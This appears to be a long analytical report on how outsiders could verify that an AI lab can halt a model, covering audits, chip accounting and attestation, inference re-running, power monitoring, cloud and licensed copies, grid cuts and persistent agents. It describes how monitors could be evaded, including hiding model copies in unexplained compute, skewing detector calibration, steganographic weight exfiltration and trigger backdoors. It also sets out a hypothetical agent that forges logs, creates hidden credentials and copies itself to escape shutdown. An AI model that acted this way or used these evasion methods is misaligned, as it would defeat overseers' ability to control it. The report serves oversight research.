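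Apollo's method would work well for testing a lab's claim that it can halt a model, although its principles focus on models that covertly subvert their developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. An evaluator could establish this only with an inventory of deployments, which a halt audit also needs. An evaluator already inside the lab could also watch unplanned rollbacks as they happened. No embedded evaluator appears to have published a test of a halt.

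### Can outsiders trust the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a lab for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" like that in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can presumably choose another the next year. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay the auditor instead. There is little evidence yet on how well those arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one over the others.

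Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators would still depend on labs to invite them. METR accepted no fee from OpenAI, yet it acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, which would address the dependence on invitations more directly. The findings of a halt audit should also be harder to soften than a judgement about whether a model is dangerous, because many of them are times and places, so the lab would have more to gain by narrowing the audit's scope beforehand.

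Audits also go out of date, because a halt mechanism can develop hidden faults after an audit, just as it can after a drill. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to let the finding lapse when an assumption fails. A finding about a halt mechanism should lapse, for example, when the lab adds a cloud partner or a region, or changes the control plane. The lab could hold drills between audits and use software to report such changes to the auditor automatically.

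Labs have good reasons to worry about confidentiality, but an auditor checking a halt seldom needs the model's weights, the secret that labs guard most closely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several levels of access to a model, including one that lets outsiders run any analysis they like without being able to copy the weights. The same approach would suit logs. The auditor would query them on the lab's own machines and take away only the results. Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but unfeasible in March 2025. METR's visits to OpenAI suggest that it has since become feasible, at least for a few days at a time.

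The inventory is more sensitive, because a list of every place that holds the weights would also help a thief. A lab could reasonably insist that auditors read it on the premises and take no notes, and Illinois allows both restrictions. The public needs only the number of locations, the time each took to stop, and the auditor's word that nothing important is missing. METR gave a similar assurance in its August report, saying that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

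Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception, and cite the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard. A lab could secretly run a copy of a halted model on chips rented through another company, whose bills the auditor would not think to request.

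## Hardware and cryptographic evidence that a model is not running

To rule out that a lab is running a halted model on chips outside its inventory, an auditor has to know about every chip that could hold the model and establish that each was doing something else. Proving that the model is running takes only one genuine answer from it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides this kind of problem into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the lab produced its models and their outputs in the way it declares; that the declared models, data and code have the required properties; that declared work accounts for the use of known data centres; and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

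### Accounting for every chip

*Compute accounting* compares how much computing a site did with how much its declared work required. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), the logs account for 97% of their use, and one copy of the halted model needs 32 accelerators. The unexplained 3% is equivalent to 300 accelerators, which could hold nine copies.

The table shows how many copies could fit in the unexplained part of the same site for other logging levels and model sizes.

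| Use that the logs explain | Unexplained accelerators | Copies needing 8 each | Copies needing 32 each | Copies needing 128 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 125 | 31 | 7 |
| 97% | 300 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logs can rule out a 32-chip copy only if they account for more than 99.68% of the site's use, or more than 99.968% at a site ten times as large. The outsider should base this calculation on the smallest number of chips that could run the model, which may be lower than the number the lab normally uses. A lab that compressed the model to fit on eight chips could hide 37 copies in the same 3%.

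These are upper limits, because most of the 300 unexplained chips may be broken, idle or running jobs that crashed before anyone logged them. But a daily average can also hide more copies running for a shorter time. If the missing 3% of chip time were spread evenly over the site, all 10,000 chips could run 312 copies for 43 minutes a day, so the outsider needs to account for chip use hour by hour.

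The 97% is itself partly an estimate. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier works out

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It can be anything from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose the outsider assumes 40% and the lab actually achieves 41%. The lab could then finish all its declared work on 9,756 chips and run seven hidden copies on the other 244, and the account would still balance perfectly. Baker and colleagues designed their framework to detect the use of thousands of chips for months, so a single leftover copy is far below its intended scale.

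### What a chip can attest to

*Remote attestation* is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about what software it is running. NVIDIA offers it on data-centre chips that support *confidential computing*, in which software runs in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes how a chip produces signed reports and how a verifier checks them. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to produce a second key, which signs the reports. The measurements are *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the firmware or settings change. The verifier follows the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not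 revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with the official "golden" values that NVIDIA publishes, as its *Architecture Overview* explains. The report must also contain a number that the verifier has just supplied, which stops the lab from reusing an old report.

The chip's attestation doesn't identify the model, because the chip measures its firmware and configuration but not the weights. A genuine chip with approved firmware could be running either the halted model or its replacement. To tell them apart, other software on the machine has to hash the weights and put the result in a signed report. The verifier has to check that software using a separate attestation from the machine's main processor.

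*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which a developer and an auditor each load encrypted files into a sealed environment. The environment hashes the model, runs the auditor's safety tests and publishes a signed statement linking the hash to the result. Under the full design, users would later receive signed evidence that their answers came from the audited model.

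The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the protection and 12 cents on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version that runs on graphics chips with confidential computing could cut the overhead to about five times.

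*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's B300 can now protect groups of up to eight chips, although a customer still can't verify all the software and settings that connect them. A model that needs 32 chips would have to span at least four of these groups.

After a rollback, attestation could prove to a user that the restored version wrote a particular answer, which would be much stronger evidence than statistical tests through the public API. Attestation is less useful for verifying a halt, because it covers only the chips that report. A lab with 10,000 chips could supply valid reports from 9,968 and leave out the 32 still running the old model. An outsider would need a list of the lab's chips from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records, and would have to treat a missing report as a failure.

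Reports can also be false. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's protections, and could use them to compromise NVIDIA's as well, according to SecurityWeek. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a lab that wants to deceive an inspector often has.

### Logs of the weights each chip has loaded

A chip could also keep a permanent log of the hash of every set of weights it loads. Each entry would include a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later one. If the lab gives an outsider the latest hash every hour, it can't rewrite earlier entries without the outsider noticing. After a halt, the outsider would search the log for the halted model's hash.

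A lab could easily defeat a search for one hash, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. The lab would therefore have to explain every unfamiliar hash in the log, and the outsider might have to test the models behind some of them.

Even an accurate log could miss a copy. A model that was already in memory when the lab announced the halt does not need to load again, so it would create no new entry. The outsider needs evidence that each chip has since restarted or erased its memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode erases memory before reuse, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the signal confirming the erasure was unprotected, so someone who controlled the machine might be able to tamper with that signal.

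Finally, the chip must be unable to load anything without recording it. Baker and colleagues propose using *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and having that software write the log. Developers have released a limited open-source tool for signing records of what a chip did. Building a log that a lab could not switch off or bypass is still a research problem, partly because the software would have to recognise disguised weights.

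### Re-running a sample of the logged work

A lab could hide a running copy of the model by inventing log entries that make the copy's chips appear to have been running the replacement model. To detect this, an outsider can rerun a random sample of logged requests on trusted machines. The formula for clean runs gives the number of requests to rerun, where *p* is the share of log entries that are false.

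*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false entries if these made up 0.1% of the records. At the 10,000-chip site, a copy of the model running on 32 chips would need false entries for about 0.32% of the work. If every entry represents the same amount of work, 935 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

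A verifier can detect a false entry only if honest entries can be reproduced. Models choose their words partly at random, but the lab can record the *seed*, the number that determines those choices. Even with the same seed, tiny rounding differences between machines change some answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr re-ran honest responses from four open-weight models and found that between 41% and 87% of the responses contained at least one mismatched token (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). The verifier therefore has to judge whether rounding could explain each mismatch, which is most plausible where two tokens were almost tied.

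Researchers have developed the method of re-running a model's answers mainly to detect theft of its weights. Theft matters for a halt because a lab can't switch off a thief's copy. An intruder who controls a server can smuggle the weights out a few bits at a time by choosing between plausible words in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that re-running the answers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model would limit the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

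October 2026 results from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the method was not ready for continuous use. They set the earlier detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous. For all four models, it missed the simpler of two attacks every time and raised an alarm in every simulated run of honest traffic. Their own test, which adds up evidence across many responses, caught that attack in all 1,000 simulated runs for each model, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and had no false alarms. But an attacker who knew the seed could choose to hide data only where tokens were nearly tied, and on two of the four models the new test almost never detected this within 250 responses.

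The lab, as well as the verifier, must trust the machines that re-run the work, because those machines would handle the lab's weights and its customers' prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls building such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the lab could prove mathematically that a particular model had produced an answer, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to re-run the model. But for models the size of Llama 2, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the lab commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and the verifier checks random paths through it. Neither method could show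 that the halted model had produced no answers, even if it proved that the replacement model had produced a particular one.

### Watching the network and the power supply

A copy that serves outside users has to receive their requests and send back answers. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world, which would send the verifier a hash of all the traffic. The verifier could later choose hashes at random, and the lab would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let each side check the device without trusting the other's equipment. Nobody has built a full version, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

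This should work well against a copy that the lab has forgotten, because its traffic would not match any declared work. A lab that was hiding a copy could conceal the copy's answers inside permitted ones. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape unnoticed even if the verifier re-ran the answers. At their assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the 10,000-chip site could hide

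10,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2 million bits per second.

If a token of plain text takes up about 32 bits, this leaves room for 62,500 tokens per second. A 32-chip copy running at the same speed would produce 64,000, so nearly all its output could leave through the monitored cables. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the lab manipulating every answer. Software that makes answers exactly reproducible would remove much of this capacity, and some such software already exists. But the device would never detect a copy that worked only with other machines inside the building.

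Power sensors can monitor the chips themselves. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained the detector only on permitted activity, which was answering requests and sitting idle. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted activity, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

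These results don't carry over directly to verifying a halt. Kimpson was looking for training, but after a halt the forbidden and permitted work are both inference. The experiment used a single small model, so it did not test whether a sensor can tell one model's inference from another's. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also looks for training, in the power use of a whole site, and had to rely on synthetic data.

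If the lab said the 300 unexplained chips had been idle, outsiders could still use power sensors to check. When Kimpson trained the detector only on a chip that was answering requests, it raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the two states are easy to tell apart.

The lab could undermine this check by running some training while the verifier is recording samples of normal work. Kimpson found that mixing 18 short samples of training into 340 of permitted work made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no false alarms to warn the verifier.

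### Chips that reveal their location or need permission to run

All these methods apply to chips the verifier already knows about. *Location verification* would help find the others. NVIDIA's own attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, but a trusted server can send a chip a question and time the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. This check depends on the chip's secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

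With *offline licensing*, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permission. The verifier could withhold permission from any chip whose work is unaccounted for. This is the only technique described here that could stop a copy of the model running in an undiscovered building, because the chip's licence would expire there too.

Licensing would require chips that their owners can't tamper with, and the millions already in use were not designed for it. Licensing would also give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down a competitor or another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the lab issue its own licences while the verifier watches.

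### Are today's tools good enough?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 paper by three researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates the readiness of measures for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development and for emergency shutdowns. The table gives its ratings for measures that would help an outsider verify a halt.

| Readiness | Measures |
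|---|---|
| High: no technological hurdles | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres periodically; monitoring data centres continuously; protecting whistleblowers |
| Medium: significant effort needed | Concentrating chips in declared data centres; placing auditors inside labs; securing weights against theft |
| Low: no working prototype | Tracking location through the chips; monitoring work through chip features; making models that run only on specific hardware |

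Measures that rely on people are mostly ready, while those that rely on special chips are not. MIRI's researchers think it is fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but they conclude that most plans for a broader halt depend on at least some measures with low readiness.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the measures that rely on people would be enough. It proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Companies already collect most of this information, so giving inspectors access would require no new technology. To find hidden projects, governments would compare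 chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that labs declare, and check satellite images and electricity use.

Sceptics object that neither country would let a rival see so much, and that tools that protect secrets can't yet withstand a determined government. Choussat and Khoja reply that both countries can already steal much of this information, and that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. Whether governments would accept inspection by a rival is a political question, but an AI company inspected by its own government would face a milder form of the same problem.

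Their technical case is strong for large projects. They compare hiding an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing, which is reasonable for a run that uses thousands of chips and many employees. A leftover copy on 32 chips is much easier to miss. If each server at the 10,000-chip site holds eight chips, the copy occupies four of 1,250 servers. An inspector choosing servers at random would have to examine about 660, more than half, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Software could check all 1,250 at once, but the inspector would then be relying on the lab's own monitoring system.

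Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. The amount of assurance depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few engineers could probably keep one copy of a model running without the many accomplices that a training run needs. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around chip- and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

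With full access, inspectors using current tools could probably find a large deployment that a lab failed to stop. Like auditors, they could find many forgotten small copies but couldn't rule out hidden ones. Better logs and sensors would make hidden copies easier to detect at known sites, but inspectors would also need a very accurate count of chips elsewhere. If a count of one million chips missed 1%, the missing 10,000 could run 312 copies of the model. Many chips also belong to cloud companies and their customers, and permission to inspect a lab doesn't give inspectors the right to enter their buildings.

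## Copies run by others: clouds, customer sites and downloaded weights

When another organisation runs a model, the lab usually needs that organisation's help to halt it. To verify that the lab can halt the model, an outsider therefore has to find out who runs it and whether they would cooperate. The table orders deployments by how much control the lab keeps.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Evidence an outsider could get |
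|---|---|---|
| The lab's own servers | The lab | Probes, a watched drill, an audit |
| A partner cloud | The cloud company, usually at the lab's request | Probes on each cloud; the cloud company's bills and its contract with the lab |
| A government or isolated network | The government, or the cloud company that runs the network for it | Court filings; reports from inspectors with security clearance |
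| A customer's site, under licence | The customer, or the data centre that houses its servers | The licence; the customer's own records |
| Anywhere, from downloaded weights | Each person who holds a copy | Public download pages and hosting services, but no complete list of copies |

### What a partner cloud promises

Amazon sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. Amazon appears to control whether the copies there can be used, since Anthropic had to ask it to revoke access to Fable 5 in June. *Model lifecycle*, the current retirement policy of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives each model one of three states. An *Active* model is on normal sale. A *Legacy* model has a retirement date, which Amazon announces six months ahead for most models and 45 days ahead for others. When a model reaches *end of life*, Amazon removes it from all regions, and requests to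 it fail.

These notice periods suit planned retirements. The policy mentions safety or compliance exceptions only for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that follows OpenAI's own terms. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on Bedrock before end of life, yet three days after Fable 5's release, Amazon announced that it was revoking access to it. So a promise of notice doesn't seem to rule out a fast halt. An auditor would need to read the private contract between Amazon and the lab, which presumably determines whether Amazon must act quickly when the lab asks.

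Amazon's retirement dates may also differ from the developer's. A lab could truthfully announce that it had retired a model from its own API while Amazon Bedrock kept serving it for months. Google and Microsoft also set their own schedules, so a model's last day can differ on each cloud.

The policy could also mislead testers. Once a model is in the Legacy state, new customers can't start using it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. A tester who signed up too late or waited three weeks between probes could mistake the refusal for a halt. But customers who had already fine-tuned the model (trained it further for their own purposes) can keep using their versions during the Legacy period and set up new deployments of them.

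A larger gap exists after the retirement date, when the public loses access to the model but a customer can keep it through a private arrangement with the developer. An outsider should ask the lab how many such arrangements it has and whether an emergency halt would end them.

Slides by a software developer, quiver (2025), show that a request for the retired Claude 2.1 returned an error message that the version had "reached the end of its life". A tester who gets this message can tell that the model was retired and that the name wasn't mistyped. But Amazon writes the message, so it is no more independent than a notice on Amazon's status page. Customers' software can also look up a model's state automatically, so a tester could record the state every hour and check whether the model stops responding when Amazon lists it as retired.

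### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

In 2026 the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might be able to interfere with Claude while the military was using it, whereas most people who ask about halting a model worry that the lab couldn't do it.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept its terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that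 using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

In a court filing quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic executive Ramasamy wrote that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch". Ramasamy also wrote that Anthropic staff could not log into a military system to modify or disable Claude during an operation, could not see what military users typed, and could supply updates only if both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon, approved them.

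The company repeated the argument in its opening brief to a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic no longer has access to Claude once the department deploys it, according to the summary of the brief in Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026). Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

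The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company on 26 March, but the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law.

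That ruling does not establish that Anthropic had a switch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company were sufficient grounds.

If Anthropic's filings are accurate, it cannot halt the copies of Claude on military systems, so it cannot honestly claim to be able to halt Claude everywhere. Labs seldom describe the limits of their control this clearly. Anthropic did so because it had a legal reason to, and another lab with similar customers might never need to.

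The Pentagon's removal order was a halt run by the customer. Its deadline was 2 September, almost six months after the order, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its own API in less than five hours. The comparison is harsh on the Pentagon, which was not responding to an emergency and had to replace software that people were using. Still, a lab that relies on a large customer to stop a model should not assume that the customer can do it quickly.

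### Why a missing switch is hard to prove

A lab would have to show that its command stops every copy in every condition that matters to prove that a halt works. Proving that the lab has no switch would mean showing that nothing it could send or build in would ever stop or alter the model. A single counterexample would disprove either claim, but a tester can never try every case.

The Pentagon could still have gathered useful evidence by disconnecting a system running Claude from every outside network for a month. No remote command could have reached the model during that time, and if it had kept working, that would have shown it did not need frequent signals from Anthropic. The Pentagon could also have compared hashes of the weights before and after the test to check that nobody had changed them.

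These checks would not find a switch hidden in the weights before delivery. Researchers have trained models to change their behaviour when a particular phrase appears in a prompt. Suppose the secret phrase were five words long and came from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The number of possible phrases would be

50,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^23,

and at a billion tests per second it would take about ten million years to try them all. Examining the weights directly might be faster, but nobody has a method that is sure to find every such trigger. There is no sign that Anthropic built one. The difficulty is that testing could not have cleared the company even if everything in its filings was true.

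Since neither side can prove its case, much depends on who has the burden of proof. The Pentagon could exclude Claude without demonstrating that a switch existed. A regulator checking a halt would face a similar choice: require the lab to account for every copy, or take on the task of finding a surviving one. A server the lab can't explain would count against it only if the lab had to account for every copy.

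### Licensed copies on customers' premises

A customer may also license a closed model's weights and run them on hardware that it owns or rents. To halt the model, the lab then has to persuade each of these customers to switch off its copy. Suppose a lab has 40 such customers, each with a 95% chance of complying within a day. If they act independently, the chance that all 40 comply in that time is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Even if each has a 99% chance, at least one copy would still be running after a day about a third of the time.

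A lab could keep some control by making each copy stop unless the lab renews that copy's permission every month. This would be a slower version of the renewable permission for replicas described earlier. An outsider could test it by asking the lab to let one customer's permission lapse. But it would give the lab the power that the Pentagon feared, and a hospital or an electricity company might refuse it for the same reason.

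In an October 2026 study, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University examined whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. In their main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a copy of a frontier model, fine-tunes it as an agent (a model that uses tools and credentials to carry out tasks) for commercial hacking work, and runs it in a rented part of a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

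The usual ways to stop the agent fail. The developer's licence controls what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no access to the agent or its servers. The agent has created more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list to revoke. It also sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. The data centre's operator could disconnect the servers, but Colgan and colleagues point out that an operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and that getting a court order to compel one takes time.

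The scenario is invented and requires several things to go wrong at once. Colgan and colleagues reply that a capable system could cause these failures itself by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise stop it. That is plausible for the false logs and hidden credentials, but the licence is an ordinary business decision. The developer could have kept a way to stop the model, or at least recorded who had one. Feldgoise and colleagues write that anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to establish, among other things, who owns the switch and how to contact them. An auditor could ask a lab for both answers for every licensee before anything goes wrong.

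### Cutting the electricity

If nobody will switch off the servers, the government could in principle order the utility to cut their power. Colgan and colleagues think this would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. They reason that in a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Cutting the power probably wouldn't work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

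Even in the favourable case, they consider a power cut "at best a weak backstop". They identify five problems that could undermine the order, including difficulty finding the building where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and uncertainty over which laws and institutions apply.

The problem is mainly legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). US electricity law does not anticipate that officials might urgently need to disconnect an industrial site, or that a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

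Even with a valid order, backup power would be a problem because it can keep data centres running without the grid, as it did in the two events that the study cites. Carrier Management (2025) reported that 60 data centres in Virginia, near Washington, suddenly switched to their own generators in the summer of 2024, when a standard safety mechanism disconnected them from the grid to protect their equipment from voltage fluctuations. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environmental regulator, reports that a fire disabled a substation in the same area a year later, and that the data centres it served used backup power for several days.

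Someone watching the utility's meter could wrongly conclude that a halt had succeeded, because the meter would show the site drawing no power from the grid whether its servers had stopped or were running on diesel generators. An outsider would need to check the generators too, and a lasting shutdown order would have to cover fuel deliveries.

Disconnecting a large site can also affect people who have nothing to do with it. In 2024 the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility had to reduce output from power plants because demand fell so suddenly. In 2026 data centres shed 3 gigawatts from PJM's grid within seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). Lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago after one data centre disconnection, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. A planned disconnection could be more gradual, but that would give an agent more time before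 it lost power.

To protect the grid, regulators are responding with rules that would require data centres to stay connected during minor voltage changes. Latitude Media expects that these rules could increase demand for backup batteries. If they do, it would be harder to shut down data centres by cutting their grid power.

Other sites will barely use the grid. Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risks, tracks 12 data-centre projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts (Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026)). Some may never open, since such projects have run into delays. But a small off-grid data centre is already operating in Virginia. When it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it kept running on diesel generators. An order to the local utility to cut power would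 have no effect on a site like that.

A data centre can still be stopped without involving the grid, because its operator can switch off individual servers. The operator would usually have good reason to cooperate. An outsider who wants evidence of a last resort should therefore test whether the operator can be reached at night and can find the right servers before considering the power company.

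### Downloaded weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to halt it. Anyone with enough computing power can run a downloaded copy offline, and the file is easy to copy again. The developer cannot send these copies a command and has no list of who holds them.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had missed a required safety test. People had already downloaded the weights and soon posted copies elsewhere.

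The developer can still make a model harder to get. It can delete its own download page and ask other hosts to remove their copies. It can also ask companies that serve the model through an API to stop, which would cut off many users who lack the hardware to run it themselves. An outsider can check these steps fairly easily by looking for files with the same hash and querying the services.

Revoking a model's licence doesn't stop an offline copy from working. Under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, the developer can't withdraw copyright permissions from people who already have the model. Meta's Llama licences let the company end its agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the files, but Meta would have to know who the user was to enforce this. Laws that target large companies may not help either. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would not automatically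 cover a small firm that runs a downloaded model.

Download counts give only a rough idea of how far a model has spread. Meta announced in March 2025 that downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion. That figure may be higher than the number of people who hold copies, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times. It also leaves out copies that people pass to one another directly.

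Derivatives make copies even harder to count. In April 2025 Alibaba reported that developers had built more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. Some were compressed copies of the originals, while others had been trained further. Many have almost no users. Removing the original from a website leaves all of them in place, and a search for the original file's hash would miss them because their hashes are different. A developer that claimed to have withdrawn an open-weight model would have to specify whether it meant the original file or everything made from it.

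### Why recall figures don't transfer to weights

Regulators have long measured how well companies retrieve dangerous products. Carmakers in the United States, for instance, must report each quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. The regulator knows how many vehicles the recall covers, and each has its own identification number, so it can calculate the share that remains unrepaired.

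Recalls work much better before a product reaches its buyer. According to figures the US Consumer Product Safety Commission presented in 2017, companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Similarly, removing weights from a hosting website prevents new downloads from that site but doesn't retrieve the copies people already have.

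A recall rate would also mean less for a model than for a heater. A company that retrieves 999,000 of a million faulty heaters has removed nearly all the danger, but a thousand remaining copies of a model could become a million again within days. Seeing someone delete a model is weaker evidence than getting a heater back, because that person may have another copy on a drive at home.

A developer could still report how long each major host took to remove the files, how many commercial services had stopped offering the model, and which had refused. Outsiders could check all three. To be accurate, the developer would have to call the result an end to distribution rather than a halt, because people could still run copies they had already downloaded. Anyone who needs a model to be haltable has to ensure that before its developer publishes the weights.

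## Agents that keep acting after a model is stopped

Even if a lab and its partners stop every copy of a model, work the model started may continue. In an agent, ordinary software passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and stores its notes. Halting the model prevents it from choosing new actions, but doesn't undo earlier ones or stop programs that can now run without it.

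### What a purchasing agent leaves behind

Suppose a factory uses an agent to buy parts. The agent's software runs on servers the factory rents and calls a lab's model through the lab's API. The lab then halts the model, and every request to it starts to fail. The table lists what remains a minute later.

| What remains | What can still happen | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job that the agent set up | It reorders bearings every Monday | The factory or its cloud company |
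| A running program that the agent wrote | It buys steel whenever the price falls below a limit | The factory or its cloud company |
| A login to the ordering system, valid for 30 days | Any program or person holding it can place orders | The factory |
| A message to a haulage firm's agent, which uses another lab's model | The haulage firm sends a truck | The haulage firm |
| An order for motors that the supplier has accepted | The supplier ships the motors and sends a bill | The factory, if the supplier agrees to cancel |
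| A setting that switches to another provider's model after an error | The agent carries on with the same task, notes and login | The factory |

The lab controls none of these. Even if its halt passed every test described so far, with every route returning errors and no copy left on any server, the factory could still buy steel that night.

The switch to another provider is especially awkward because the halt triggers it. Businesses set up this switch to keep working through outages, and the software can't distinguish an outage from a halt ordered because the agent was dangerous. The lab would see only that the factory's requests had stopped.

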